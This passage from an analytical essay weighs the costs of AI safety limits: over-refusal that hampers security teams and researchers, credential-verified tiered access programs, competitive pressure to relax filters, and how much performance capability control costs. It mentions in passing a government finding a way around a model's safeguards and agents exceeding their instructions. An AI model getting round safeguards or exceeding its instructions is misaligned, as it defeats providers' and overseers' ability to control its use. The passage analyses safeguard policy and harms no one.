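Bianco argues that attackers don't have this disadvantage because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse them. He recommends that security teams record how often their models refuse and keep an alternative ready. He calls the aim "operational sovereignty", meaning that the team has the final say over what its AI may do.

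Cisco sells security products, and Bianco doesn't measure how much time people lose to refusals across many incidents. The Hugging Face case also involved a refusal, so it doesn't show how well falling back to a weaker model would have worked for the investigators. But a fallback helps only if the second model accepts the request, and Opus 5 has cybersecurity filters of its own.

Bianco's claim that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning also creates some tension in his argument. If they have, a defender who can run one loses little beyond the trouble of setting it up when a commercial model refuses. If the gap is still large, defenders lose more, but the limits also keep something valuable from attackers. The penalty is most clearly unjustified for an organisation that can't run its own model and faces attackers who can.

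Anthropic replies that the same request may come from a defender or a criminal, and that the best models could give criminals help they couldn't get elsewhere. It called the filters stricter than ideal at launch, narrowed them over the following months, and lets security professionals apply for fewer restrictions.

### Access for people who can prove who they are

Tiered access gives some users more capability than others, based on evidence about who they are. This lowers *p* in the earlier formula for the users who get more access. Suppose one in 1,000 unknown users asking a virology question is malicious, but only one in a million verified researchers is. A provider should then block the unknown users and answer the verified researchers whenever *H* is between 999 and 999,999 times *B*.

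Wybitul proposes a system that uses a classifier to assign each answer to a subject, such as advanced virology, and checks whether the user has the credentials for that subject. Everyday subjects would need no credentials. For high-risk ones, an outside company would check the user's institutional email address and ask the institution to confirm the affiliation. The provider would still refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone. In borderline cases, it could answer but keep a more detailed record for later review.

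Wybitul thinks the provider should also publish the requirements so that people can obtain credentials before they need them. This matters a great deal for security teams, because applying for access after discovering an intruder is too late.

Anthropic runs two such programs. Its Cyber Verification Program gives defenders some Opus and Sonnet models with fewer cybersecurity filters, and the company said in September that Mythos models would follow soon. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives researchers a version of Mythos 5.1 with filters suited to professional research, but keeps the other safeguards on, so a verified biologist doesn't get help with cyberattacks. OpenAI has a life science program for selected institutions that already have service agreements with it, and considers each institution's biosafety, security and intended use. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards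 can cause "high friction" for some researchers.

A developer could also build the tiers into the model. With GRAM, the developer would switch on a removable virology module only for approved users. Wybitul suggests a related design in which the model learns to activate its virology module whenever it needs that knowledge, and the activation triggers a check of the user's credentials. The developer would then not have to rely on a separate, weaker classifier to detect virology requests, but the design is theoretical and Wybitul reports no experiment with it.

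Every version of tiered access requires users to give up some privacy, because they have to reveal their identity or employer and the provider may keep records of sensitive research. Scientists working on unpublished results and companies investigating a break-in have good reasons to dislike that.

Verification also takes time. On 9 June, Anthropic said that some biomedical researchers would get access in the coming weeks. In late August, it still limited biology and chemistry researchers to Opus models and had enrolled only the first participants in its access program. On 1 September, it expected to open enrolment soon. Nearly three months after the filter was introduced in June, most scientists therefore still could not use the program meant to remedy it.

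Some people may never qualify. When Mythos 5.1 came out, it was available only to certain organisations in the United States, though Anthropic said it was working with the US government to include others in the country and abroad. OpenAI's requirement of a service agreement favours established institutions. A student, an independent security researcher or a scientist at a poorly funded university may have an equally good purpose but much weaker documentation. These users may also be the least able to afford to run their own model.

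Checking someone's credentials doesn't reveal what they plan to do. In a September report on misuse, Anthropic described blocking a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic said the research could have led to better vaccines or a more dangerous virus. People who apply for scientific funding are usually affiliated with an institution, so checking affiliation alone might have let this request through. Someone who wasn't approved can also gain access to an approved account.

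The same case shows how much these programs rely on companies' judgment. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in a report carried by NDTV that AI developers were having to make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. Government involvement in Anthropic's life science program partly addresses this criticism, but it also gives one country's government a say in which of the world's scientists can use the model.

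### Pressure to relax the limits

A developer that restricts its model may lose customers to one that doesn't. The competitor can also argue that the restrictions achieve little, because an attacker will use something else.

That argument is partly right. A limit prevents only the harm that the restricted model would add beyond the best available alternative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has a 1% chance of success without AI, 4% with an open-weight model and 10% with the best commercial model. Restricting the commercial model lowers the chance from 10% to 4%, because the attacker can still use the open-weight one. If open-weight models improve until they give the attacker a 9% chance, the same restriction lowers the chance by only one percentage point, while legitimate users lose as much as before.

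Restrictions can also push legitimate users towards systems with no safeguards. A security team that moves all its work to an open-weight model gets fewer refusals, but the original provider can no longer monitor the team's account for signs that someone is using stolen credentials or that an agent is exceeding its instructions.

The argument depends on how good the alternatives are for each task. Anthropic says Fable 5 could give a malicious biologist capabilities available nowhere else. If that is true, a competitor's unrestricted model is no reason to relax the biology filter. Searching source code for vulnerabilities is different, since many tools already do it and defenders gain a lot from it. Relaxing the limit on vulnerability searches while keeping the biology filter is consistent with this distinction, although Anthropic doesn't say that competition influenced its decision. It presents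 the changes in Fable 5.1 as a response to customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards.

If every developer judges its model's risk against what other developers' models already allow, each can truthfully say that its own model adds little. Limits can then disappear without anyone deciding that the total risk is acceptable. A limit that applied to all commercial developers would remove much of the pressure to drop limits, but it would not affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

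Governments can push for stricter limits. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after their release. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers* links the suspension to a US export ban, which came after the government said it had found a way around the safeguards. The ban ended amid reports that Anthropic had added further protections. A filter that is too weak can therefore hurt users more than one that is too strict, because they may lose access to the whole model.

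### Does capability control cause most of the alignment tax?

The alignment tax includes development time and computing as well as lower performance. *Position* conjectures that capability control, rather than alignment itself, causes most of the lost performance. However, the over-refusal it cites supports this only if refusal training counts as capability control.

The conjecture is plausible for systems like Fable, whose filters send all requests on some subjects to a weaker model. Alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions, so on some tasks it may make the model more useful on balance.

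A proper test would compare four versions of the same model: one with neither alignment training nor capability control, one with only alignment training, one with only capability control, and one with both. If the four scored 70, 69, 65 and 64 on a set of tasks, alignment would account for one point of the loss and capability control for five. The tasks would have to be a realistic mix of work, since a benchmark full of virology questions would make almost any biology filter look like the main cause of the loss.

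Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 provide only part of this comparison. They have the same weights, so the 5-point gap between them on Terminal-Bench is probably due to the filters. But both have also had the same alignment training, so the gap doesn't measure any gains or losses from that training. No published comparison of the pair includes a version without that training.
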